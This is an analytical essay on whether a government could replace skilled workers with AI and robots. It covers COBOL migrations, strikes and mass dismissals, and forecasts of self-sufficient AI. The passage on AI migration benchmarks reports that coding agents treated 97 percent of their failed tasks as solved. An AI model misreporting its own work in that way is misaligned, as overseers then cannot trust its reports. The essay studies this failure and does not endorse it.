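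About 3,000 people applied. Within three weeks, New Jersey said it was "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs" (Michigan Public, 2020). Two COBOL specialists in the same story doubted that the language was to blame.

Later evidence mostly supports them. In *Labor commissioner*, Munoz (2020) reported that the state labor commissioner thought states with the most modern systems had the same problems. The commissioner blamed federal rules and expected a $200 million upgrade to do little about the delays. A labor commissioner had an obvious reason to blame somebody else, but Michele Evermore, who later studied New Jersey's system for Rutgers University, said that no state paid benefits on time in 2020. WPG Talk Radio's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID* quotes her as saying that states also had to set up three new benefit programs, which took about a month on average. But she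 also counted the lack of available COBOL programmers among the difficulties.

The Heldrich Center's *New Jersey’s Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) recommends fixing policy and process before technology. New Jersey improved its unemployment service even though it was still running COBOL in late 2023.

The 3,000 applicants are reassuring for a ruler because they show that a government can find people who know an old language. But a volunteer who knows COBOL still has to learn what a particular state's program does, and the quickest way is to ask someone who has worked on it.

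### The plan to rewrite Social Security in months

In March 2025, WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* described a much faster plan to replace COBOL. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, was assembling a team to move all of Social Security's systems to a language such as Java within a few months. An agency technologist told WIRED that one big risk was "not paying someone at all and not knowing about it."

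On April 17, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the agency's assistant inspector general to investigate whether a rushed overhaul could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bloomberg reported a much slower plan for an AI-assisted upgrade that would take three years and cost $1 billion (summarized in Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*).

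By September other priorities had replaced the rapid rewrite. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) drew on dozens of insiders, who said that DOGE had ignored upgrades the Social Security Administration urgently needed. DOGE's staff had looked for evidence of fraud instead, without success. Several of them had since taken permanent jobs at the agency, some as its top technology officials. A government can give newcomers control of a system within weeks, but Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting head, thought these newcomers did not know what they were doing.

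### How an AI-assisted migration works

Moving a program to a new language or computer is called migration. With AI, a careful one goes roughly as follows:

1. **Map the dependencies.** Software lists which programs read or change which files, and in what order they run each night.
2. **Recover the rules.** An AI reads the code and describes each rule in plain language. People who use the system check the descriptions.
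3. **Translate.** The AI writes a new program and tests it on small cases.
4. **Run both programs.** The old one keeps making the real payments while the new one processes copies of the same records.
5. **Compare the outputs.** Software lists every difference, down to the cent, and somebody finds out which program is right.
6. **Switch over.** The agency moves a few recipients at a time and keeps the old program ready in case of trouble.

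AI can now read old code quickly. The Canadian province of Alberta used AI agents to review 466 million lines of government code in about 20 hours, according to AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 470 years of full-time work. At the agents' pace, Social Security's 60 million lines would take less than three hours. However, Alberta wanted an overview of its systems' health and security, which requires less detailed analysis than recovering every rule.

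AI also recovers rules from old code fairly well. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes how Croatia's public technology provider, APIS IT, used AI to document mainframe jobs from the early 1990s that had little or no documentation. IBM, which sells the tool, reports that operators verified the descriptions as 100 percent accurate. In *LegacyCodeBench*, a test of how well AI documents 200 COBOL programs, five models scored between 86 and 92 percent. If AI got one rule in ten wrong in a system with 1,000 rules, the later steps would have to catch 100 mistakes.

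### A translation that looks right

Suppose a state pays a disability benefit of $900 a month and deducts 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $400. The manual contains this rule, and the main part of the program applies it. But if a record contains the letter K, the program starts deducting at $600 instead. A programmer added this exception in 1987 after a court settlement, and nobody updated the manual.

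The AI finds the rule about K. It also finds that no program still in use ever assigns that letter, concludes that the rule is obsolete and leaves it out. The new program is tidy, matches the manual and passes all 200 tests, because the testers wrote them from the manual too. But old records still contain the letter, as the parallel run reveals:

| Record | Letter | Earnings | Old program pays | New program pays |
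|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $300 | $900 | $900 |
| 2 | None | $700 | $750 | $750 |
| 3 | K | $500 | $900 | $850 |
| 4 | K | $700 | $850 | $750 |

Suppose 3,000 of a million records contain a K. A random sample of 200 records would have a 55 percent chance of including none of them, and even a sample of 1,000 would have a 5 percent chance. Running all the records through both programs produces a list of underpaid people whose records all contain a K, so the cause is easy to find.

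The comparison shows that the programs disagree, but not which one is right. The letter might reflect a court order or an old mistake that has led to decades of overpayments, so someone has to find out or decide which program is correct.

A month of parallel running also tests only the rules that apply that month. To test a rule that extends benefits whenever unemployment passes 10 percent, the state has to replay records from a past recession or invent some. Mathematical proof can't fill this gap in general because, as *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) explains, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Existing tools can prove equivalence in particular cases, but the paper describes them as impractical for COBOL and Java. Expert review is too slow for large systems.

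### How well AI translates

*COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduces two AI models trained on COBOL. About 98 percent of their translations from COBOL to Java compiled into runnable programs, but only 81 percent of one model's translations and 84 percent of the other's passed the tests. So about one translation in six or seven compiled but gave wrong results. The models did far worse at translating Java into COBOL, with 27 and 35 percent passing.

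AI coding agents had more difficulty with longer tasks. In April 2026, Tchourakov and colleagues at Factory, a company that sells such agents, published results on hundreds of tasks in old programming languages. The best agent completed 42.5 percent of all the tasks and 34.8 percent of those in COBOL. In one payroll task, an agent's program deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, yet passed 24 of 29 tests. A COBOL program with a wrong deduction runs normally, whereas a failing Java program usually produces an error message that shows the agent where to look. In 97 percent of the failures, the agent treated the task as solved.

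Newer models have improved quickly. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tested models on rebuilding whole programs in another language, using hidden tests of how each new program behaved. GPT 5.4 passed 35 percent of these tests and GPT-6 Astra passed 68 percent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 70 percent; it took just over three hours and cost $46 per program. Ten COBOL programs made up a quarter of the score, and the published averages imply that the leading models passed about 70 percent of the tests on those programs too.

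A pension system that gets 70 percent of cases right is useless, and AI models rarely copied a program perfectly. In 120 migrations between modern languages, Claude Fable 5 reproduced all the tested behavior six times, and no other model ever did. The graders hid the tests, so the models had no parallel run to learn from. An agency could show an AI every mismatch between the old and new systems and let it try again, so these scores probably understate what a full migration could achieve.

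OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, calls translation only half the challenge, because the new program must also preserve the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and behavior in daily use. The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic and expects that more than 70 percent of mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will fall short of their intended benefits, because managers overestimate generative AI (Davison (2026), in *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). Gartner made this forecast in June, before OpenAI's results. It also judges projects by what a business hoped to gain, but a ruler might accept a costly and disappointing migration if it ended the need for uncooperative programmers.

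### What governments have finished

The government migrations completed so far are small. When the only developer who maintained its SharePoint applications left, Alameda County in California used an AI agent to rebuild them. Its public works agency now uses two of them daily, and Alameda County ITD's *AI-Powered Application Solutions* reports that the work went at 13 times the speed of the traditional approach. This is close to the case skeptics have in mind, because the one person who knew the system had left. But the applications were web pages on a modern platform, much simpler than a tax system.

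Alberta has gone further. Its staff have used AI to develop some replacements for old applications, according to The Logic, and have published their tools for other governments to use. Anthropic, whose models Alberta uses, says one ministry still has 185 legacy applications, which the province plans to analyze and modernize with AI.

A government could stop depending on COBOL programmers without finishing a migration if an AI could maintain the old code. Across all the old languages that Tchourakov and colleagues tested, AI agents were roughly four times as successful at fixing bugs as at migrating programs. COBOL bugs were the hardest to fix, though, because nothing indicates that the output is wrong. The government would still need mainframes and people to repair them.

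### Why software should go first

Old software should be easier to hand over to machines than most other things skilled workers maintain. Maintaining it takes no manual work, so Moravec's paradox does not apply. A government can copy its tax software and records overnight, whereas it can't make a thousand copies of a power plant for robots to practice on. An AI can then try a change on the copied software, run a million old cases, and discard the change if the results are wrong.

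A gradual switch limits the harm from undetected mistakes. If an agency with 70 million recipients switched all of them at once, an error in 0.3 percent of cases would affect 210,000 people. If it started with 1 percent of recipients, the error would affect about 2,100, and the agency could return them to the old program. Going back becomes harder once the new program has sent wrong payments or saved records in a form the old one can't read, so the agency would have to keep both sets of records up to date for a while.

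A faster migration also leaves less time for the rules to change. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the rules would change during a one-year migration, compared with 40 percent during a ten-year one.

Until then, the programmers' leverage depends on timing. Software can run for a long time without the people who wrote it, as Twitter's did after its mass layoffs, so a strike in a quiet month might achieve little. A strike is a greater threat just before a new tax law takes effect, or when unemployment claims jump 27-fold in a month, because the government needs the software changed at once. A ruler could weaken even that threat by freezing the rules, but then the tax system couldn't respond to a crisis.

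### Who decides what the rules are

Knowledge of why a rule exists is harder to copy than the rule itself. In the example, a retired official may be the only person who remembers the 1987 settlement. An AI could search court records and old letters for it, but only if somebody kept them. A dictator could ignore the settlement and cancel the exception, since nobody could sue. That would be riskier if the 3,000 people were the widows of police officers, because the dictator depends on the police.

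Someone must also have the authority to approve changes to the software. In a democracy, officials answer to courts and legislators for what their software does. A dictator can let anyone loyal approve changes, without knowing how to program.

Access to the systems is a more practical source of power. An administrator who controls the passwords to a payment system can stop payments without knowing any COBOL. When GAO examined DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems, it made six recommendations for tighter controls, including tools to block people from sending unencrypted payment information. A ruler would want similar controls, such as requiring two administrators to approve every important change. Few people need administrator access, so the ruler could choose them for loyalty, but any one of them could do more damage than a department of programmers on strike.

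## What happened when skilled workers left or were replaced

Skilled workers can stop a system on purpose, as when an administrator locks a payment system, but they can also do damage just by leaving, because machines then wear out with nobody to repair them. These effects occur at very different speeds, and both appear in the record of strikes, mass dismissals and occupations.

### Iran's oil strikes, 1978–79

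Oil revenue funded the Shah's government, and Iran was producing about six million barrels a day when strikes began to spread through the industry in September 1978. By early November, roughly 37,000 workers in the south had joined and output had fallen to just over one million barrels a day, according to *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018).

Output fell this fast because workers shut down production. In September, 500 manual workers at the Tehran refinery went on strike, but production continued because office staff kept working in the control rooms. At Abadan, then the world's largest refinery, the maintenance departments walked out on October 28. Production halted the next day, when the workers who ran the refining process joined them. In the oil fields, one supervisor and a few colleagues cut off three production units by closing a valve on the pipeline they shared. The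 loss of maintenance workers had a slower effect. With less than a third of the usual staff at work, oil leaks went unrepaired, which specialists thought could eventually become dangerous.

The government raised wages by 22 percent, arrested about 200 strike leaders and sent soldiers to force workers back. It also brought in retired workers and navy technicians. The navy technicians didn't know basic things, such as which way oil should flow through the pipelines, and caused an estimated $3 million in damage at one oil field. By November 24 output had nearly returned to normal, mainly because about 80 percent of the strikers had gone back to work.

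The recovery lasted little more than a week. In December the workers went on strike again, this time to remove the Shah. They now had elected committees, and merchants and clergy were raising money for them. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 workers quit, as Jafari reports in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Output fell as low as 75,000 barrels a day (Brelis, *One Man's Word Is Law*), and the army and the ministries ran short of fuel. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and the monarchy fell in February.

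The oil strikes that helped bring down the Shah of Iran are the skeptics' best case, although mass demonstrations also played a part. Jafari knows of no other revolution whose outcome depended so heavily on oil strikes.

The industry's later troubles are weaker evidence because their causes overlap too much to show how much output Iran lost for lack of skilled workers. The new government set a lower target of 3.5 million barrels a day and had difficulty reaching it. MERIP's *Iran's Oil Workers* (1980) mentions floods, sabotage, the absence of foreign technicians and a shortage of spare parts after an American boycott, which reportedly led crews to strip some facilities to keep others going. Officials at the national oil company denied that the departure of foreign experts had caused the drop in output, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iranian oil*. Iraq then invaded in September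 1980.

### Venezuela's dismissed oil workers

In December 2002, workers at Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, joined a general strike against President Hugo Chávez. The strike initially cut output by two thirds from 3.0 million barrels a day, according to *Effects of crude oil supply disruptions* (2011), a review by the US Energy Information Administration. Estimates of the lowest output range from 340,000 barrels a day, given by former PDVSA officials in the Oil & Gas Journal article *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*, to 700,000.

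Chávez held out for two months, then retaliated by firing more than 18,000 people, almost half the workforce, and barring them from jobs at any company that did business with PDVSA (*Venezuela's loss of thousands of oil workers has been other countries' gain* (2014)). The company lost 75 percent of its engineers, 70 percent of its research scientists and half its refinery staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On*.

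The company had lost three quarters of its engineers, but production mostly recovered without them. The government called in retirees, and output rose faster than many analysts had expected (Christian Science Monitor, *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*). In November 2003 the government claimed 3.3 million barrels a day, while outside agencies estimated 2.6 million (Houston Chronicle, 2003). According to the EIA, output was back to about 85 percent of its earlier level within a year.

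Those engineers affected output more in later years. An old oil field yields less each year unless the company treats its wells and drills new ones. Suppose fields left alone lose 20 percent of their output a year. If the company makes up nine tenths of that loss, output falls by only 2 percent a year, which is easy to overlook but adds up to a 26 percent drop after 15 years. If the company makes up only half, the drop is 79 percent. PDVSA failed to offset the decline of its older fields, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Venezuela and PDVSA*. By early 2019 it produced less than a third of the 3.5 million barrels a day that Venezuela had pumped in 1998 (Energy Job Shop's *Oil workers fleeing Venezuela’s crisis*).

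The firings were only one cause of PDVSA's decline. The Baker Institute's *Weathering Collapse* says they left the company with limited ability to operate effectively, but it also blames the government for taking too much money out of PDVSA and for nationalizing most of the industry. Caracas Chronicles' *TWENTY Years of Pdvsacide* (2018) adds unpaid contractors, fuel subsidies, US limits on financing and low investment after oil prices fell in 2014.

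The order of events helps separate these causes. The United States imposed its broad oil sanctions in January 2019, after output had fallen by two thirds, so they cannot explain that fall, though earlier limits on financing probably made it worse. The effect of losing the workers is easier to measure in the first year after the firings, when there was no war and no such sanctions. The shortfall then was about 15 percent, and the sudden shutdown of wells during the strike may have caused part of it. In later years, lost skill and lack of money reinforced each other, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

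Venezuela's electricity grid also lost skilled workers, but mostly because they emigrated when inflation made their wages nearly worthless. In March 2019 most of the country lost power for days. The government blamed American sabotage, while Venezuelan engineers blamed a brush fire under the power lines from the Guri dam, where crews had not cleared the vegetation. Several attempts to restart the grid failed, and many backup power plants were already out of order.

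### American air traffic controllers

On August 3, 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 air traffic controllers in the United States went on strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, fired more than 11,000 who did not, and barred them from getting their jobs back.

During the strike, about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers took over (*More than a Labor Dispute*). These 5,900 people, about a third as many as before, handled 75 to 83 percent of the earlier airline schedule, although the strikers had expected most flights to stop.

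They could do so because the government had cut the work to what the available staff could handle. AIN's *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (2006) describes months of preparation, during which officials moved hundreds of military controllers to where they would be most useful. The government also closed many small towers, transferred their staff to busier ones, and held planes at the gate until there was room for them in the air. NTSB investigators interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors and concluded that nobody had compromised basic safety procedures to keep planes flying.

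Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) found that there were fewer controllers than before the strike and that only 66 percent were fully qualified, against a goal of 75 percent. According to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991), the system was still about 700 controllers (4 percent) short ten years after the strike, and some of the busiest facilities had much worse shortages.

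Half of the replacements were supervisors, most of whom had once been controllers. An automated state that replaced its supervisors with software would lose this reserve of skilled people, so it would need software that could do the strikers' work too.

### A nuclear plant under occupation

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. The Ukrainian staff kept working under Russian military commanders. An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report from the first months of the occupation, summarized by the news agency MIA, found that soldiers sometimes kept operators out of parts of the plant, including the water intake. The fire brigade had 80 people instead of 150. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that such stressful conditions could lead to more human error.

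Russia set up its own company to run the plant and pressed workers to sign contracts with it. In early 2024 it barred those who still refused. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by then the workforce had more than halved in two years and the training center had only 119 of its 260 instructors. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, brought in people from Russian plants. A later IAEA update put the staff at about 5,000, up from the year before but far below the prewar level, with 800 vacancies. The plant's managers said Rosatom normally uses much smaller crews than Ukraine does.

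In April 2026 Grossi told the Kyiv Independent that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown." All six reactors have been off since September 2022, so they now give off much less heat, which leaves operators more time to deal with a fault. Russia has therefore shown that it can keep the reactors cool with a mixture of pressured and imported workers, but it has not shown that it can generate electricity with them.

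The reactors are off mainly because the war threatens the plant's power and cooling water, and a full crew of willing workers would face the same dangers. Fighting has repeatedly cut the plant's power lines, and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. On July 14, 2026, the plant lost all outside power for the 22nd time in the war. Ten of those losses came in the previous three months (Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP grid fragility worsens*). Diesel generators have started automatically when the power failed. Fighting held up a fuel delivery planned for May, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though the plant said it had enough for more than ten days.

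### Twitter with a fifth of its staff

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees within days. Many others left after he demanded that they commit to long hours. In April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 people remained.

Twitter kept running with a smaller staff, although some former engineers had predicted that it would soon collapse. Software already restarted failed programs and moved work away from broken servers. The worst problems came when the remaining staff changed something. At the end of 2022, Musk had a large data center in Sacramento emptied in a hurry, and the service was unstable for about two months. He later called the move a mistake. In March 2023, a faulty change by one engineer broke links and images across the site for about an hour.

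Twitter's case shows that years of earlier automation can keep a complex system running after most of its staff have gone. But it is weak evidence about power plants, because many of those who left Twitter worked in sales or content moderation, the company could hire new engineers, and users can manage without a social network for an hour.

### Knowledge lost without a conflict

Employers can also lose a skill because nobody needs it for a while. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

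Engineers built a new plant to make Fogbank, a material used in W76 nuclear warheads, and followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product did not come out right. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and that modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect interview with them would not have revealed it. Production resumed in 2008, after the problem had cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the warheads' refurbishment by about a year. Intel copies its factories in every detail to guard against this kind of loss.

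The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said that calculations alone could not settle whether a new design would work. They also relied on judgment, which took years to learn from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build their first bomb. The United States took about three years. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each took longer, although they knew a bomb was possible and some had help from people who had worked on the American one.

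MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation designed no weapons, the skill could die out and later designers would have to reinvent it. Their comparison of the American project with others has a weakness, since the American project had far more money and people than most of them. They accepted that modern computers would make reinvention easier. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and maintains its arsenal with simulations and old test data, but this is little evidence of whether its younger designers could create a new weapon.

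### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time to failure | Substitutes | Coercion | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 | Days to weeks, because workers stopped production | Retirees and navy technicians, who damaged equipment | Arrests and forced work | Weeks after the first strike; output never regained its earlier level after the revolution |
| Venezuela, from 2002 | Weeks during the strike; years after the firings | Retirees and remaining staff | Dismissal and a ban on related jobs | About 85% of output within a year, then a long decline |
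| US controllers, 1981 | Capacity fell by 17 to 25% at once; no collapse | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | Dismissal and a ban on rehiring | Still short of staff after ten years |
| Zaporizhzhia, from 2022 | No major failure clearly due to staffing | Workers from Russian plants | Military control and pressure to sign contracts | Reactors still off |
| Twitter, from 2022 | Weeks to months, with short outages | Remaining engineers and new hires | None by a government | Usually within hours |
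| Fogbank | About ten years, when the government needed it again | New engineers | None | About eight years |

The clearest evidence on losing workers comes from the US air traffic controllers, Twitter and Venezuela's first year after the firings, because neither war nor sanctions on the industry affected the results. In all three, most of the service continued, as it did when American engineers left China's chip factories. But some skilled people stayed in every case, so we can't tell from them what would happen if everyone left. Two of the employers also chose when their workers would leave.

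Retreating Iraqi troops badly damaged Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, but the country's output passed its prewar level in less than four years, according to the EIA. The agency credits the absence of internal conflict and outside interference. If that is right, a country with money and willing workers can repair severe damage faster than a divided country can restore an industry whose equipment is largely intact.

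### Coercion, imported workers and training

People who are forced to work may not work well. When soldiers made the Abadan strikers return to the refinery, many of them worked as slowly as they could. Managers responded by splitting the maintenance workers into morning and afternoon shifts, which made it easier to see who was holding back.

It is harder to coerce people into doing careful work when the results appear late. If a mechanic ignores a small crack in a pipe, guards and monitoring software may not detect it until the pipe bursts a year later. The ruler would need a second expert to inspect the first one's work, or a machine that could find the crack.

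Imported workers are most useful when they already know the equipment. Russia could send staff to Zaporizhzhia because the plant's reactors have a Soviet design that Russia also uses at home. The Iranian navy's technicians had no such experience with oil fields. In 2020 Iran, which was under American sanctions like Venezuela, sent technicians and equipment to help restart Venezuela's refineries. A ruler who expects trouble with local workers could therefore buy the same machines as an ally. That would make the ruler less dependent on citizens but more dependent on the ally.

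Training replacements takes longest, so the ruler needs other people to do the work for the first years. Reagan relied on supervisors and the military, and Chávez relied on retirees. Both made the wait longer by refusing to take strikers back. Many of the Venezuelans went to work abroad, so a later government could not easily have recalled them either. A ruler who cared more about output than punishment might dismiss only the organizers and pay everyone else to return.

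### Deferred maintenance

A shortage of maintenance workers can stay hidden for months because most parts last well past the date when a careful crew would replace them. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts and normally replaces each one every five years, or about 17 a month. If the replacements stop, 17 more parts become overdue each month. Suppose each overdue part then has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month:

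breakdowns in month *m* ≈ 0.01 × 17 × *m*

| Time since replacements stopped | Total extra breakdowns |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 |
| 1 year | 13 |
| 2 years | 50 |

Doubling the time roughly quadruples the total number of extra breakdowns. The remaining staff can handle one extra breakdown in three months, but by the end of the second year they face about four a month. That leaves them even less time for preventive work, so the real total would probably rise faster than this.

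This delay weakens a strike by maintenance workers, but it can also mislead the ruler. In December 2003 PDVSA insisted that it had almost fully recovered from losing nearly half its employees, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003). Production figures could not reflect the wells that nobody was preparing for the following years. A ruler could use software to list every part overdue for replacement, but would still need someone to replace them.

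Iran's oil workers could stop production at once, without waiting for equipment to wear out, because they controlled the valves. If software controlled the valves, a maintenance crew could stop production at once only by disabling machines by hand. The crew would need access to the equipment, and a government could punish them as saboteurs even if it tolerated strikes.

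## Forecasts of when machines could maintain themselves

A ruler who can't replace maintenance workers today may be able to later, so workers' leverage depends partly on how soon machines could maintain themselves. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about robots and partly because they are forecasting different things: an ability shown in a laboratory, a product on sale, or machines in place across an economy.

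### Ten years or fifty

In June 2026 Cotra and Lee forecast when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are for when the machines will be deployed, since a robot in a laboratory can't keep a power grid running.

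In her essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra expects companies to automate physical work while AI becomes much more intelligent. She expects at most a couple of years between machines being able to do this work and companies using them for it, because the AI industry adopts new technology readily and can take over the work of suppliers that are slow to automate. She also sees a route to self-sufficiency that needs few ordinary robots, in which a superhuman AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop.

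Lee's main reason for caution is that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University, where wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunch. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects repairs, the human labor of looking after the robots, and thin profits. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots, and he thinks that prototype is still a long way off.

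Thin profits would deter a government less than a company, but it would still need people to repair the robots.

### Abilities, products and machines in use

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, gives much earlier dates, but they are for when AI will have certain abilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

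Both forecasts concern desk work. They matter for robots because AI that can do research could also design robots and their control software. If AI companies are close to automating their own research, they may also be close to robots that can build and run power plants. But some factory jobs that look simple, such as folding sheet metal, are very hard for machines to learn, and a new factory needs permits and deliveries of materials no matter who designs it.

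Surveys give little help in choosing between these views. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers, most of them not roboticists, when it would be feasible for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording influenced the answers more than any knowledge of robots did.

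In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and argues that forecasters go wrong when they confuse one stage with another. In 2018 he predicted that a robot that can get around almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

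In mid-2026, Brooks scored his own forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as help with washing and getting out of bed, and that no robot would carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door. He marked both predictions correct 18 months early because he saw no real progress toward either kind of robot. He also thinks his product dates for the home robot may prove too early.

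A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it holds whether the machine arrives a day after the date or never. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that he can recognize hype, but weaker evidence about when robots will arrive. Scoring his predictions also depends on how terms are defined. He predicted that driverless taxis with arbitrary pickup points would not come before 2032. Waymo appears to offer them already, but Brooks doesn't accept that its cars drive themselves, because people help them remotely and close their doors. By that standard, a state whose machines needed occasional human help would not count as automated, even if it had cut its workforce by 90 percent.

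| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Ability | Likely in 2027 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outdo people at all work | Ability | 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Product | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| Brooks | Robots in use come close to human dexterity | Machines in use | After 2036 |
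| Cotra | AI becomes self-sufficient | Machines in place | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | AI becomes self-sufficient | Machines in place | Under 10 percent by 2046, median 2076 |

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But Brooks found that his own predictions about robots, cars and spaceflight, which many people had thought pessimistic, were a little too optimistic overall. Self-sufficient AI needs both software and machines, so neither record is enough to establish when it will arrive.

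### Counting the people who sustain AI

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, and wants researchers to track the number as it shrinks. Economists' input-output tables could provide a first estimate. They record what each industry buys from every other, so a researcher can trace a purchase back through its suppliers and add up the workers involved.

Suppose data centers buy $300 billion of chips a year. For every $1 million of sales, chipmakers employ 2 people and spend $0.4 million on materials and machines. Their suppliers employ 5 people per $1 million of sales and also spend $0.4 million on suppliers of their own, and so on up the chain. The number of workers behind each $1 million of chips is then

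2 + (0.4 × 5) + (0.4² × 5) + … = 5.3

which comes to 1.6 million people for $300 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how suppliers can employ more people than the chipmakers themselves.

The result would differ from the smallest number of people who could keep AI going. That minimum could be higher, because a mine that sells 1 percent of its output to the chip industry may need its whole crew to produce anything. It could also be lower, since a chip factory can do without the people who make its office chairs. Researchers would also have to decide whether to include the farmers who feed the technicians. A government would want separate totals for people inside and outside its borders, since it can police only the first group.

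### How fast robot numbers are growing

The supply of robots is easier to track. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), the market research firm Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. In August, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 total. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three different counts for the first half of the year: 19,100, over 22,000, and over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

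If shipments keep doubling, the time to reach a target is

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 50,000)

The table applies this formula to several growth rates. The rates for robots come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The rate for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, 38 percent a year, comes from Brooks, who considers it very high for a complex technology.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years to 1 million a year | Years to 100 million a year |
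|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Yearly doubling | 12 months | 4.3 | 11 |
| Falcon 9 launches, 2018–2025 | 26 months | 9.3 | 24 |
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 98 months | 35 | 90 |

Market analysts mostly expect slower growth than the yearly doubling that would give 800,000 humanoid robots in 2030. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 500,000 for that year. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The research firm Omdia's forecast is closer to yearly doubling, with more than a million a year possible by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

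These rates can be compared with Cotra's guess. Suppose 30 million people keep AI running, each working 40 hours a week, and a robot works 140 hours a week at half their speed. About 17 million robots could then replace them. If each robot lasted five years and production doubled every year, that many would be in service in about seven and a half years. If production grew only as fast as Falcon 9 launches did, it would take about fifteen years. Production could therefore grow fast enough to meet Cotra's date, provided that robots can do the work and the AI industry doesn't need many more workers by then.

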